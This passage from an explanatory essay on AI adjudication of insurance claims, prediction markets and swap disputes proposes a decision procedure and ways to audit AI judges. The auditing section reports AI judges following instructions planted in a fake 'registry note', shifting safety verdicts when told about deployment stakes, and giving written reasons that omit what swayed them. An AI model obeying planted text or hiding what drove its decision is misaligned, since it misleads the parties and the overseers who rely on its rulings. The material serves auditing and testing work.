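These experiments also used short disputes about particular words. An actual home insurance policy may have an exclusion on page 12, an exception to it on page 13 and an endorsement (an added page that changes the terms) at the back. Current models are good at following such cross-references, so they may do better on long, explicit policies than on a single vague word. But a high score on those policies would be weak evidence of how well the models interpret vague words, which cause many disputes.

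### When the measurement decides

Parametric insurance avoids most of these arguments because the payout doesn't depend on the customer's actual loss. In 2017 the French insurer AXA launched a flight-delay policy called fizzy, which used a smart contract to pay travelers automatically if their flight was at least two hours late. Travelers didn't have to file a claim, and AXA had no discretion to refuse payment. Weather policies work the same way, for example by paying farmers when a weather station records too little rain.

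The weakness is called basis risk, which means that the measurement that triggers a payment doesn't always match the loss. Suppose 1,000 travelers each buy a policy that pays $300 if their flight arrives at least two hours late. Fifty of them arrive that late, so the insurer pays $15,000. Fifty travelers also lose $300 each on hotels and new tickets, for the same total of $15,000. But only 30 of them were on flights that triggered a payment. The other 20 arrive between one and two hours late and miss a connection, so they receive nothing.

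Total payments equal total losses, but $6,000 of the $15,000 goes to the wrong people. Twenty travelers lose $300 and get nothing, while 20 others get $300 for an inconvenience that cost them nothing. An ordinary policy would require receipts and pay the right 50 travelers. If handling each claim cost $60, that would add $3,000 and raise the break-even price from $15 to $18 a traveler.

Many people would sensibly choose the cheaper policy for a flight, since losing $300 seldom ruins anyone. A farmer has more to lose. If the crop fails but the policy doesn't pay because the weather station, 20 miles away, recorded a shower, the farmer loses both the harvest and the premium.

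An insurance policy that pays out on a measured event still has to define that event. In *Germanwings v Henning* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide when a flight arrives. EU law entitled a passenger to €250 if he arrived at least three hours late. His plane touched down 2 hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position 3 hours and 3 minutes late. The court held that a flight arrives when at least one of the plane's doors opens, because until then the passengers are still confined on board. The case concerned a statute, but the same ambiguity arises in an insurance policy that pays on "arrival". The insurer can remove it by naming the data source and the exact event. Because the insurer can't know in advance which flights will be late, it has little chance to write the definition to disadvantage a particular customer, but it can still set the threshold just above the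 delays that cause most losses.

### The rules now in force

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to review care. Only a physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and the software must consider the patient's own history, not only group data. An insurer may still let software approve a request. Treating denials and approvals differently is sensible because a company that pays its own claims is more likely to be too strict than too generous.

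Other states have passed similar laws. Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each denial and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. The Arizona wording comes closest to addressing the problem in the Cigna case, because a clinician who clicks through a batch may technically satisfy a law that only requires a clinician to decide.

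These laws would probably not have helped Gene Lokken. Tunheim dismissed the plaintiffs' claims under state insurance statutes because federal law governs Medicare Advantage. Federal law also shields many large employers' plans from state insurance rules. Medicare's regulations require plans to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, after most of the denials in the lawsuit, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use software to predict the length of a stay but couldn't end coverage based on the prediction alone.

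The main document for insurance in general, including home and car policies, is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, adopted in December 2023. Roughly half the states have issued a version of it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written program for governing their AI systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, supervise outside vendors, and be ready to show regulators the records. The bulletin creates no right to a human decision. It mostly restates that existing laws on unfair claims handling apply whatever tools insurers use.

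The commissioners have also drafted an evaluation tool, which a dozen states agreed to try out in 2026. It is a set of questionnaires that examiners can send to an insurer to learn how many AI systems it uses and for what, who oversees them, how the riskiest ones work and what data they use. The questionnaires could reveal systems like PxDx before a journalist does, but the insurer supplies the answers, so examiners would need to check them against claim files.

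Medicare has brought AI-assisted review to its traditional program, which had seldom required advance approval. A pilot called WISeR began in January 2026 in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

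The companies in the pilot did not write Medicare's coverage rules and don't pay for the treatments, so they don't have an insurer's usual conflict of interest. But they have a different one, because Medicare pays them a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare adjusts these payments for quality and lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like. Both measures reduce the incentive to refuse too many requests, though the companies still earn their money from refusals.

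## How an AI adjudicator should weigh the words against the purpose

An insurer's software decides claims that the insurer has to pay, while UMA's voters decide other people's bets and sometimes their own, so the same rule for weighing words against purpose is unlikely to suit both. The table compares the main cases on five points that affect which rule fits.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Did strangers rely on it? | Adjudicator's stake | What was in doubt | Appeal |
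|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy's bitcoin sale | Polymarket, which added a note later | Yes | Some voters may have had bets | Meaning | None after the vote |
| Khamenei | Kalshi | Yes | Fees either way, but an affiliate trades | Meaning: which text counted | None outside Kalshi |
| Zelensky's suit | Polymarket | Yes | Some voters may have had bets | Meaning | None after the vote |
| Iran peace deal | Polymarket | Yes | Some voters may have had bets | Fit | None after the vote |
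| Venezuela's election | Polymarket | Yes | Some voters may have had bets | Meaning and facts | None after the vote |
| AAA's AI arbitrator | One or both parties | Rarely | None in the result | Varies | Very narrow |
| UnitedHealth's care denials | The insurer | Members relied on a standard form | The insurer pays | Mostly facts | Four levels, seldom used |

When strangers relied on the wording, an adjudicator should use only the evidence of purpose that all of them could see. Two builders who have exchanged text messages for a year know much more about each other's intentions, and an arbitrator can fairly use that knowledge.

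Considering purpose also doesn't help with some of these disputes, such as one over how many days of therapy a patient with a broken leg needed. Because appeals are unavailable, narrow or little used, an AI adjudicator's mistakes will usually stand, so any check has to come before payment.

### A missed payment arranged in advance

Credit default swaps are the clearest example of a conflict between a contract's words and its purpose. The buyer pays a regular fee for protection against a borrower's default. After a "credit event", such as a failure to pay, the seller pays the buyer the difference between the debt's face value and the auction price of the cheapest eligible bond.

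The investment firm GSO owned $333 million of this protection on Hovnanian, a US homebuilder. K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) describes the refinancing that Hovnanian announced in December 2017 with GSO's help. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of Hovnanian's 8 per cent notes, and Hovnanian would then deliberately skip the interest it owed that subsidiary on 1 May 2018. Half a year's interest on those notes is $1.04 million, just above the $1 million needed for a credit event.

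Hovnanian would also issue new notes with an interest rate so low that some observers expected them to trade at 50 cents on the dollar, while its other debt traded at or above face value. If the new notes set the auction price, GSO's protection would pay about $166 million. Without them, GSO would have received very little, even after a valid credit event.

Market participants expected the skipped payment to count, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing* (2020). The rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry body that publishes the standard definitions, left the decision to a committee of ten dealers and five investors. ISDA (2018) explained that such committees compare public information with the definitions and may not consider anyone's intent or good faith, which keeps decisions predictable and quick.

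The committee never ruled, so nobody knows whether it would have adopted the literal answer. A fund manager that had sold protection sued, the parties settled on 30 May, and Hovnanian paid the interest the same day, just before its deadline, as Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol* describes.

ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* kept the old test but added an exception for missed payments that neither result from nor cause a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. The guidance lists signs of a contrived default, such as an arrangement whose essential purpose is to trigger a payout, or unpaid debt that only affiliates hold. Signs of a genuine default include an earlier announcement of financial distress and unpaid debt with several holders. No single sign is conclusive, and the committee may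 presume that a default is genuine if nothing suggests otherwise. A second amendment limits the extra payout from bonds issued well below face value.

### Three positions

The argument for following the words strictly is that traders price them. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content an adjudicator fills in afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to interpret and apply. A rule suits a market with thousands of traders, because an extra hour of drafting saves all of them from guessing. Polymarket used the same text for every deadline in the Strategy series, so one more sentence would have covered them all.

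Strict reading also protects against favoritism. Ori Katz of Bar-Ilan University ran two experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners and found that sympathy for a litigant swayed them less when he told them to focus on a law's plain meaning. This argument is stronger for human judges than for models, since sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 in Posner and Saran's car-accident case.

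The Hovnanian case is a problem for this position. If arranged defaults count, a seller of protection has to price the chance that somebody will arrange one, which K&L Gates compares to insuring buildings that their owners may burn down. A strict reader can answer that the remedy is to write a better text next time, as ISDA did. That is a fair answer for a standard form that lasts for years, but the new definitions took effect in January 2020, two years after Hovnanian announced the deal, and most prediction markets don't last nearly that long.

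People who favor following the evident purpose think a literal adjudicator rewards people for looking for loopholes. Swap prices are useful because they reflect a borrower's financial health, which they do only if borrowers try to avoid default. Unexpected literal rulings also drive customers away. In his article for a16z crypto, Hall describes people who gave up prediction markets after an outcome that seemed to contradict the spirit of their bet.

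Purpose is hard to apply when a contract between strangers has several evident purposes, as it may. Some people in the suit market were betting on the end of the war and others on Zelensky's wardrobe, so an adjudicator who picks one of these purposes has more or less picked the winner. Purpose is a better guide when both sides share an aim, as in Hovnanian, since hardly anyone would sell protection knowing that the buyer could arrange the default.

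The remaining position is to follow the words by default and depart from them only on grounds published in advance, as the swap committees now do where the parties have adopted the 2019 supplement. UMA's voters follow a looser version, in which PolymarketGuide describes the written criteria as the primary guide but says the oracle also considers a market's spirit and intent, especially at its creation. Without a list of grounds, voters can cite spirit and intent to justify either answer. Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* calls for a published rulebook on how explicit wording relates to broader sentiment.

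Exceptions also have drawbacks. Mondaq's *ISDA's CDS Consultation* (2019) warned that the swap amendments would add "discretion, subjectivity, and uncertainty", and every losing side has a reason to argue that its case is exceptional. ISDA acknowledges in its guidance that the exception may exclude missed payments that nobody contrived, if something other than financial trouble caused them. But the presumption that a default is genuine should keep most cases simple, and traders can read the grounds for an exception before they trade. Some uncertainty in rare cases seems better than a rule that encourages parties to arrange defaults.

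Language models make this position more attractive because they make a standard easier to apply. If traders can test the model before they bet, the standard gets some of its content before anyone acts, which Kaplow considers the main advantage of rules.

### What people do when they have to agree

UMA's voters and some panels of models decide under pressure to agree with each other, which may favor literal readings. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) tested this as part of a project with 5,794 participants. In one scenario, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a law meant to prevent accidents punishes any driver with a trace of alcohol on the breath. A driver who has used mouthwash breaks the letter of this law but not its purpose, while a driver on ecstasy violates its purpose but not its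 letter.

People in 15 countries tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit, though the strength of this tendency varied greatly between countries. Legal experts favored the letter more than laypeople did. In a separate two-player game, players read the rules more literally when they had an incentive to match each other's verdicts without communicating. The researchers' explanation is that people disagree about a rule's moral purpose but can all see its text.

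UMA designed its voting to be a game of this kind. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a result needs the agreement of 65 per cent of staked tokens, and when this version launched in 2023, voters lost about 0.1 per cent of their stake for each wrong or missed vote.

Token votes are often less literal than the experiment would suggest. In the Venezuela market, voters passed over the source that the rules called primary, and in the Strategy market they went against the original wording. This is probably because players in the experiment could not talk, so the text was their best shared reference. UMA's voters also have Discord, past votes and Polymarket's notes, and UMA's *Voter Guide* recommends looking at the market odds. Voters can converge on any of these.

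Models that answer separately play this game only if they gain by agreeing, as they would if a network fined the validators in the minority. With such fines, if most models lean towards the literal reading, it becomes the safe vote, and a unanimous panel is weak evidence that the reading is right. This is a guess about operators' incentives, since the experiment tested only people. But it is a good reason not to pay panels for agreement, and to have each model list the reasonable readings before it chooses one.

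### A procedure for deciding

The comparison suggests the following order of steps.

1. Fix the text. Use the terms that people could read when they committed their money. A later note counts only if the platform posted it before anyone could tell which side it would help.
2. Check for a stake. If the adjudicator's owner gains from one answer, the AI may rule against its owner, but an independent person must make any decision in the owner's favor.
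3. Establish what happened from the sources in the contract. If the evidence is still arriving, wait until a reasonable cut-off instead of treating silence as a No.
4. Read the words with the background that everyone relying on them could know. If only one reading is reasonable, apply it unless step 5 forbids it.
5. Depart from clear words on two grounds only: somebody arranged the event or tampered with the source in order to change the payout, or the literal result makes no sense for either side. Whoever wants the departure has to prove the ground.
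6. If two reasonable readings remain, prefer the one that fits a purpose both sides could see. If that doesn't decide it and the author of the text is one of the parties, read the text against the author.
7. If the answer is still unclear, escalate to a person with no stake. If that person can't choose either, split a market or void a two-party contract.

A split should follow the last price before the dispute. Suppose Yes was trading at 10 cents and No at 90. Paying 50 cents to each side would give a recent Yes buyer five times the purchase price and cost a recent No buyer 40 cents a share. Paying 10 and 90 would leave both roughly where they were. Voiding means returning what each side paid, which is simple between two builders but would require a market to recover profits from people who sold weeks ago. It is a poor remedy in insurance, because a refunded premium would cover little of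 the damage to a flooded house.

The grounds in step 5 are deliberately narrow. They would have stopped the Hovnanian trade, but people who bet on Maduro would still be paid even if his government invented the result, because nobody fakes a national election to win a share of $6 million in bets. Many people will find this hard to accept, and a platform that shares their view should add a ground for fraudulent official results to its rules before trading starts.

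Whoever maintains the list of grounds should not also decide cases. The swap industry has been moving toward this separation, partly because its committees have their own conflict of interest. City AM's *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citadel and Elliott among their 2026 members. A review described in ISDA's *A Cornerstone of CDS Clearing* (2024) recommended adding independent members and letting a simple majority refer complex questions to an outside panel. According to Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*, the industry has had a charter since July 2025 for a separate governance committee that can amend the committees' rules but takes no part in their decisions.

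### The Strategy market under this procedure

Polymarket posted its note after Strategy's filing, when anyone could see that the note would help No, so step 1 excludes it. The model has no bets. The filing establishes the sale and its dates. Galaxy calculated that the sale was only 0.0038 per cent of the company's bitcoin, but the rules covered the sale of "any" bitcoin. Nobody has suggested that Strategy sold the coins to win a bet, so the answer is Yes.

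That answer hurts people who believed the platform's note. Someone who bought 1,000 No shares at 99 cents after reading it would lose $990. The procedure favors traders who relied on the original rules, and the fairest way to help the others would be for Polymarket to compensate them, much as Kalshi covered losses in the Khamenei market.

The case would have been harder to decide if Strategy had first disclosed the sale in August. The wording and purpose would still favor Yes, but holders of No would have waited more than two months for their money, and the rules set no cut-off for disclosure. A model would have to choose one, and any date would be somewhat arbitrary. Two or three weeks might suit most traders, but the market would then sometimes pay No when a sale had happened.

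### Paint in the bath

The sculptor with the paint-filled bath, from Purushothama and colleagues' experiment, makes a good test claim. Her policy covered a sudden "flow of water".

The insurer would pay the claim, so under step 2 its model may approve it but not refuse it. GPT-4 would have approved it, and if that was a mistake, the insurer would have borne the cost. A more careful model would distinguish paint from water and pass the claim to an independent reviewer.

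The reviewer might well refuse the claim. Only 17 per cent of people thought the policyholder was covered. She did not crack the bath to collect the money, and it makes sense for an insurer to limit a policy to water. Neither ground for departing from clear words therefore applies. Yet the policy would have paid if the same bath had cracked with water in it, and she presumably bought the policy to protect against indoor leaks.

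The result changes if 17 per cent of readers is enough to make the other reading reasonable. That reading isn't absurd, since many paints are mostly water. Step 6 would then apply, and both the purpose of the policy and the rule that ambiguous wording is read against its author would favor her. So her claim depends on how many readers it takes to make a reading reasonable. Courts have no agreed number, and the insurer shouldn't choose it, because a higher threshold would save it money.

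## How AI adjudication can be audited

Someone independent of the insurer would have to set that threshold, then check that the insurer's model applies it across thousands of claims. Prediction markets and arbitration bodies need similar checks. The usual check measures how often a model's decisions match past ones, which takes little work but leaves out most of what a losing party would want to know.

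### Why agreement with past decisions is not enough

The official result of a past market may be wrong, as it probably was in the Strategy market, and disputed markets are too rare to have much effect on an average score. An auditor should therefore score disputed markets separately and not assume that their official results are correct.

Some of the agreement between a model and a platform is also due to chance. If 80 per cent of a platform's markets resolve No, a program that always answers No will agree with 80 per cent of the results. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports raw agreement alongside Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance. If the model and the platform each answer No 80 per cent of the time, they would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that agrees 90 per cent of the time then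 has a kappa of (90 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The model's training data or search results may also contain the outcome. Posner and Saran avoided published court cases partly because the decisions could have been in a model's training data. An instruction to ignore later news, like the one Wen and colleagues gave their models, is a weak safeguard. Switching off live search and supplying copies of the evidence saved before the decision is safer. The auditor can also question the model about a case before supplying the file, and drop the case if the model gives the correct result. For a model trained recently, that may leave only disputes from the last few months.

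### Blind expert panels

An auditor can get a better answer key by having people decide the same cases blind. The auditor gives, say, five experts the rules as they stood when people committed their money and the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision, but not the official result, the market price, the model's answer or each other's votes. The experts should not all be lawyers, since legal experts tend to read rules more literally than the people who trade on them. Anyone who follows these markets remembers famous cases, such as the dispute over whether Zelensky's jacket counted as a suit, so the auditor should use obscure disputes or change the details.

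Having five experts each spend an hour on each of 150 cases, at an illustrative $200 an hour, would cost $150,000. That is a lot for a small platform, but about 7 per cent of what Kalshi spent covering losses in the Khamenei market.

When a panel of five experts is unanimous, a model's answer can be scored as right or wrong. Three-to-two splits are harder to score. An expert agrees with the majority in 60 per cent of these cases on average, so a model that matched the majority 65 per cent of the time would seem to beat the experts while doing little better than a coin toss. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this kind of illusion in existing evaluations, where AI judges often appeared to match or surpass humans when researchers merged conflicting human ratings into one label. The remedy is to report results separately for unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two cases, and to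 compare the model with individual experts within each group.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that experts can also disagree because an item has several correct ratings, depending on how the rater understands the instructions. The auditor should therefore ask each expert whether the opposite answer would also be reasonable. If most say it would, neither answer is an error, and the model should get credit for escalating the case as ambiguous. If each side thinks the other is plainly wrong, the experts are probably applying different rules of interpretation, and someone has to choose between those rules before anyone can grade the model.

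A model that gives probabilities can be scored more finely. If three of the five experts on a panel say Yes, the panel's figure is 0.60. The model's penalty is the square of the gap between its probability and that figure, so an answer of 0.95 gets 0.1225 and an answer of 0.65 gets 0.0025. Five votes are a rough measure of informed opinion, so the penalties are informative only when averaged over many cases. The experts may also share a blind spot, which no scoring method will reveal.

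### Five tests that need no answer key

An auditor can test a model without knowing the right answer by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the model's answer changes. Testing two versions of 150 cases, with three runs per version, takes 900 runs, or $450 at an illustrative 50 cents a run. Paying lawyers to confirm that the altered cases still have the same legal answer costs far more. The main limitation is that a model can pass by being consistently wrong. A model that always answers No would pass nearly every test, so these tests can only supplement the panel.

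The most basic test is to reword the rules without changing their meaning and see whether the verdict changes. The auditor has to separate the effect of the wording from the model's ordinary inconsistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this by giving each of 25 AI judges an instruction twice and a reworded version twice. Rewording reduced agreement by about 6 percentage points more than repetition did when the judges had to say whether a statement was true, and by 18 points more when they had to rate a summary from 1 to 5. A contract that resolves to Yes or No is closer to the true-or-false task, which is mildly reassuring. The legal evidence is less reassuring. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, rewording the question changed between 14 and 23 per cent of the verdicts that five fairly small open models gave in human-rights cases.

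When a model fails this test, who gets paid depends on incidental wording, and whoever writes the prompt could pick the winner by choosing a synonym. But a model can also fail because the auditor's paraphrase changed the meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, in which one rewritten instruction had reversed the meaning of Yes and No. This mistake is even easier to make with contract rules, since near-synonyms such as "sells" and "disposes of" don't mean quite the same thing.

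Changing the parties' characteristics shows whether the model favors a kind of person. In the car-accident experiment, Posner and Saran varied details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, and GPT-5 ignored them. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) does this with real judgments. It changes only the sentences that reveal a party's characteristics, and puts each version in a separate query so that the model can't compare them. It also distinguishes bias from unequal accuracy. If a model were 5 points too harsh on one group and 5 points too lenient on another, its errors would be equally large for both, so comparing error rates would not reveal the bias.

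The auditor should swap only details that no rule makes relevant, such as names, wealth and nationality. Changing who wrote an insurance policy, for example, should change the answer, because a court reads an unclear term against the party that wrote it. The equivalent test for a prediction market is to reverse the question. If a model answers Yes when asked whether Strategy sold any bitcoin by 31 May, it should answer No when asked whether Strategy kept all of its bitcoin until then. A model that answers No to both is biased towards No, as Kota's models seemed to be when evidence was missing.

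An auditor can test whether money influences an AI's ruling by changing only the sum at stake, for example from $500 to $50 million. The closest published evidence comes from a study in which no money was at stake. In *Context Over Content* (2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues had three AI judges label chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, and added one sentence about what the scores would mean for the chatbot. Under a neutral prompt, one judge labelled 33.1 per cent of a set of borderline responses unsafe. When told that high scores would lead to the chatbot's release to millions of people, which ought to make a judge more careful, it labelled only 23.3 per cent unsafe. This was the largest fall in 72 comparisons.

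If a model fails the stakes test, its rulings depend on their consequences as well as the evidence. An insurer's model, for example, could interpret policies more strictly when claims are expensive. The easiest fix is to hide the amount at stake from the model, though the contract often states it. A platform may still send cases involving large amounts to a person, so the auditor should test the model's answer separately from the decision to escalate.

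An AI model's decision can depend on which side is presented first. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 set-ups of AI models on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the judges. Each set-up read an argument for each side and then decided the appeal. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 11 per cent, and was 14 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.1.

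Counting how often the first party wins would have missed most of these order effects. GPT-5 Nano, on its minimal reasoning setting, chose the first party 51 per cent of the time, which looks neutral, but it changed its answer in 58 per cent of trials when the parties' order was reversed. The test cases were deliberately hard, and answers should be steadier on ordinary claims. Still, when a model's answer depends on the order, a party can lose because of who filed first. Running every case in both orders and escalating when the answers differ roughly doubles the computing cost, but seems well worth it.

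Suttle and Lillis also varied the quality of the arguments. The stronger advocate won about 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. This test has no obvious pass mark, because a judge should sometimes respond to a good argument. An auditor can at least check that, in cases where the panel was unanimous, nobody loses because of a clumsy brief.

The last test is to insert a false source. *Cited but Not Consulted* describes adding a fake "registry note", with an instruction to find a violation, to the facts of human-rights cases. Five models then found a violation in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. These figures overstate the note's effect, because half of the cases were real violations. The models' verdicts differed from those they gave without the note in 19 to 41 per cent of cases, which is still high. The models had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the leading commercial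 models may be harder to mislead.

An auditor should plant both false instructions and false evidence, because they reveal different weaknesses. If a model follows an instruction planted in the file, it can't reliably tell evidence from commands and shouldn't decide anything unsupervised. Relying on a convincing fake news report is a mistake that a careful person might also make, so the auditor should show the same report to the panel. The auditor must run this test on a closed copy of the web, or the fake report could mislead people in a real market.

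### A test of letter against spirit

All five tests check for influences that shouldn't affect a model's answer. An auditor can also measure how much weight the model gives to a contract's wording and to its purpose, both of which should affect the answer.

The method comes from experiments on how people apply rules. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) uses the example of a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign, meant to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A noisy dog violates both the sign's wording and its purpose. A well-trained guide dog violates only the wording, a badly behaved monkey only the purpose, and a group of colleagues having dinner neither.

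A contract on whether a company "sells any of its bitcoin" by a deadline, meant as a bet on whether it will give up any of its holdings, can also have four versions. In the first, the company sells coins on an exchange, so the words and the purpose both favor Yes. In the second, it sells coins to a wholly owned subsidiary. The words favor Yes because this is a sale, but the purpose favors No because the group's holdings don't change. In the third, it gives coins to a lender to cancel a debt. The purpose favors Yes because its holdings shrink, but the words favor No because this is not a sale in the ordinary sense. In the fourth, it moves coins between its own wallets, so both favor No. Some lawyers would call the payment to the lender a sale, so the panel has to confirm what the words and the purpose favor in each version before the auditor uses it.

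Suppose that the auditor writes many such sets and the model answers Yes at these illustrative rates:

| | Purpose favors Yes | Purpose favors No |
|---|---|---|
| Words favor Yes | 98% | 70% |
| Words favor No | 25% | 2% |

To find the effect of the words, compare the two rows within each column and take the average:

((98 − 25) + (70 − 2)) ÷ 2 = 70.5, or about 71 points

For the purpose, compare the columns within each row:

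((98 − 70) + (25 − 2)) ÷ 2 = 25.5, or about 26 points

This model relies mainly on the words but gives the purpose some weight. Whether that is good depends on its instructions. Under the procedure in the previous section, clear words prevail with two narrow exceptions, so a model following it should answer Yes almost always in the top row and almost never in the bottom one. The illustrative model goes against clear words in 30 per cent of the conflicts in the top row and 25 per cent of those in the bottom one, which is far too often. Where the words are ambiguous, the same procedure tells the model to use the purpose, which should then have a large effect. The auditor therefore needs one set of cases with clear words and another with ambiguous ones.

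The 70 per cent could also describe two different models. One might give the same answer every time it is run on a given case, Yes in seven cases out of ten and No in the other three, so that a trader could learn to predict its rulings. The other might answer Yes in 70 per cent of its runs on every case, so that any one ruling depends largely on chance. Running each case repeatedly distinguishes the two.

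Nunes and colleagues tested 13 models this way and found that both text and purpose affected the answers. Across four smaller recent models, the text had roughly twice the effect of the purpose. The models followed the text more closely in examples already published online than in matching ones written for the study, so an audit that reuses well-known examples may overstate how literal a model is in practice. Reasoning effort also changed the results for some models. When the researchers raised it from low to high for Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the text fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an audit at one setting may not hold at another. The study used rules about dogs, shoes and vehicles, with no money at stake, so its findings may not carry over to contracts and prediction markets.

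### How many cases are enough

Suppose that an auditor draws 150 cases at random and the panel finds no errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198

If an auditor checks 150 cases and finds no errors, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 2 per cent. A single error raises that limit to about 3.1 per cent. When there are no errors, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

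An error rate of up to 2 per cent may be too high, since a platform that settles 50,000 markets a year could then make up to 1,000 wrong payouts. If 1 per cent of markets lead to a dispute, a random sample of 150 will include only one or two disputed markets, so the auditor learns almost nothing about accuracy on disputes and needs another 150 cases drawn only from disputed markets. Proving a very low error rate takes a much larger sample. At the panel's rates, 3,000 cases would cost $3 million, so this is practical only where answers can be checked quickly.

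The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the sample, but traders can make sure that they don't. If a model misreads one type of contract that makes up 0.5 per cent of markets, a random sample of 150 would contain none of that type about 47 per cent of the time (0.995¹⁵⁰). A trader who discovers the flaw can buy the side that should lose, or create more contracts of that type if the platform lets users write them. If those contracts attract a fifth of the money, the platform pays that fifth to the wrong people, even though the audit was conducted honestly and calculated correctly.

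Arbitration has a milder version of this problem. If both sides can predict the model's answer, they will tend to settle, so the cases that reach it will be those where its answer is hardest to predict. Auditors therefore need people whose job is to search for cases that the model gets wrong, as well as random sampling. A platform could pay a reward for each case found, but somebody who could make $1 million from a flaw has little reason to report it for $10,000.

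### Do the written reasons reflect how the model decided?

The evidence suggests that reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for much of this work. Gupta and colleagues ran a keyword search on 4,560 of one model's reasoning records and found no mention of the consequences described in the prompt, although its verdicts had shifted. The search could have missed oblique references. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model occasionally named a winner that its own reasoning seemed to reject. In a small set of explanations that Nunes and colleagues read, models tended to argue from a rule's text even when only its purpose had been violated.

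*Cited but Not Consulted* includes a test that asked models whether a confidentiality agreement contained one obligation, and then asked about a different obligation in the same agreement. On 12 agreements where the two correct answers differed, the models changed their answer only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. Some of the failures to change were plain error, since these models were not very accurate on contracts, but the result still means that naming the right clause is poor evidence that a model applied it.

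Human judges are not obviously better at disclosing what influenced their decisions. In the war-crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, the human judges favored the sympathetic defendant, but none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

It is still worth requiring the model to give reasons, because a sound argument from the contract justifies a result however the model arrived at it, and the losing party can check whether the quoted clause exists and supports the conclusion. But only comparisons between cases can show whether the model would have treated someone else the same way. The auditor can also test explanations directly. If the model's explanation is that a company's filing decided the case, the auditor can remove the filing and run the case again. If the answer stays the same, either the filing wasn't decisive or other evidence was enough, and a few more deletions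 will usually show which.

### Records and auditors

These checks can be done afterwards only if the operator has kept the right records. For each case, it should keep the rules, every later note with its posting time, the complete prompt, the exact model and settings, and copies of the evidence as the model received it. It should also keep the output of every run, including discarded ones, and any changes a person made. Proof of which model ran is useful but covers only one of these items. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that a single answer can hide rival readings, so the record should also list the readings the model considered.

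UMA logs the prompts, costs and verdicts of every run of its Optimistic Truth Bot, which is a good start. An auditor would particularly want to see the answers that the bot's overseer rejected for contradicting the market price. Without them, nobody can tell how often the price led the overseer to reject a correct reading of the rules.

Storage costs little, but privacy is a harder problem because insurance files contain medical records and most arbitrations are confidential. An auditor can work on the operator's premises and publish only totals, but outsiders then have to trust the auditor.

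The auditor should have no stake in the results and no part in building the system. For Kalshi, the CFTC could approve the auditor, and state insurance commissioners could do the same for insurers. If the audited company pays, the fee should be fixed regardless of the findings. Auditors of prediction markets must not trade on them, because a trader could profit from a list of the model's mistakes. For the same reason, auditors should publish an error only after the operator has fixed it. They should also keep some test cases secret so that a developer can't tune the model to pass.

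Another AI model can help with an audit cheaply, but it is a poor independent auditor. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent votes, because the models made the same mistakes.

### Appeals and model updates

Successful appeals are a ready source of hard cases, and the auditor should add each one to the collection used for later tests. As with Medicare denials, the auditor also needs a random sample of unchallenged decisions. A developer who uses an appeal to improve the model should not count the same case as evidence of improvement. If people with bets on the result decide the appeal, their ruling should enter the answer key only after a blind panel has agreed with it. Any change to the model's instructions that follows from an appeal should apply only to new contracts, because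 applying it to existing ones would be like posting another note after people had placed their bets.

An audit applies only to the version of the model it tested. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 would have doubled the share of legally correct answers in the car-accident case, so an old audit can understate a model's accuracy as well as overstate it. A change to the prompt, the search tool or the reasoning setting also counts as an update.

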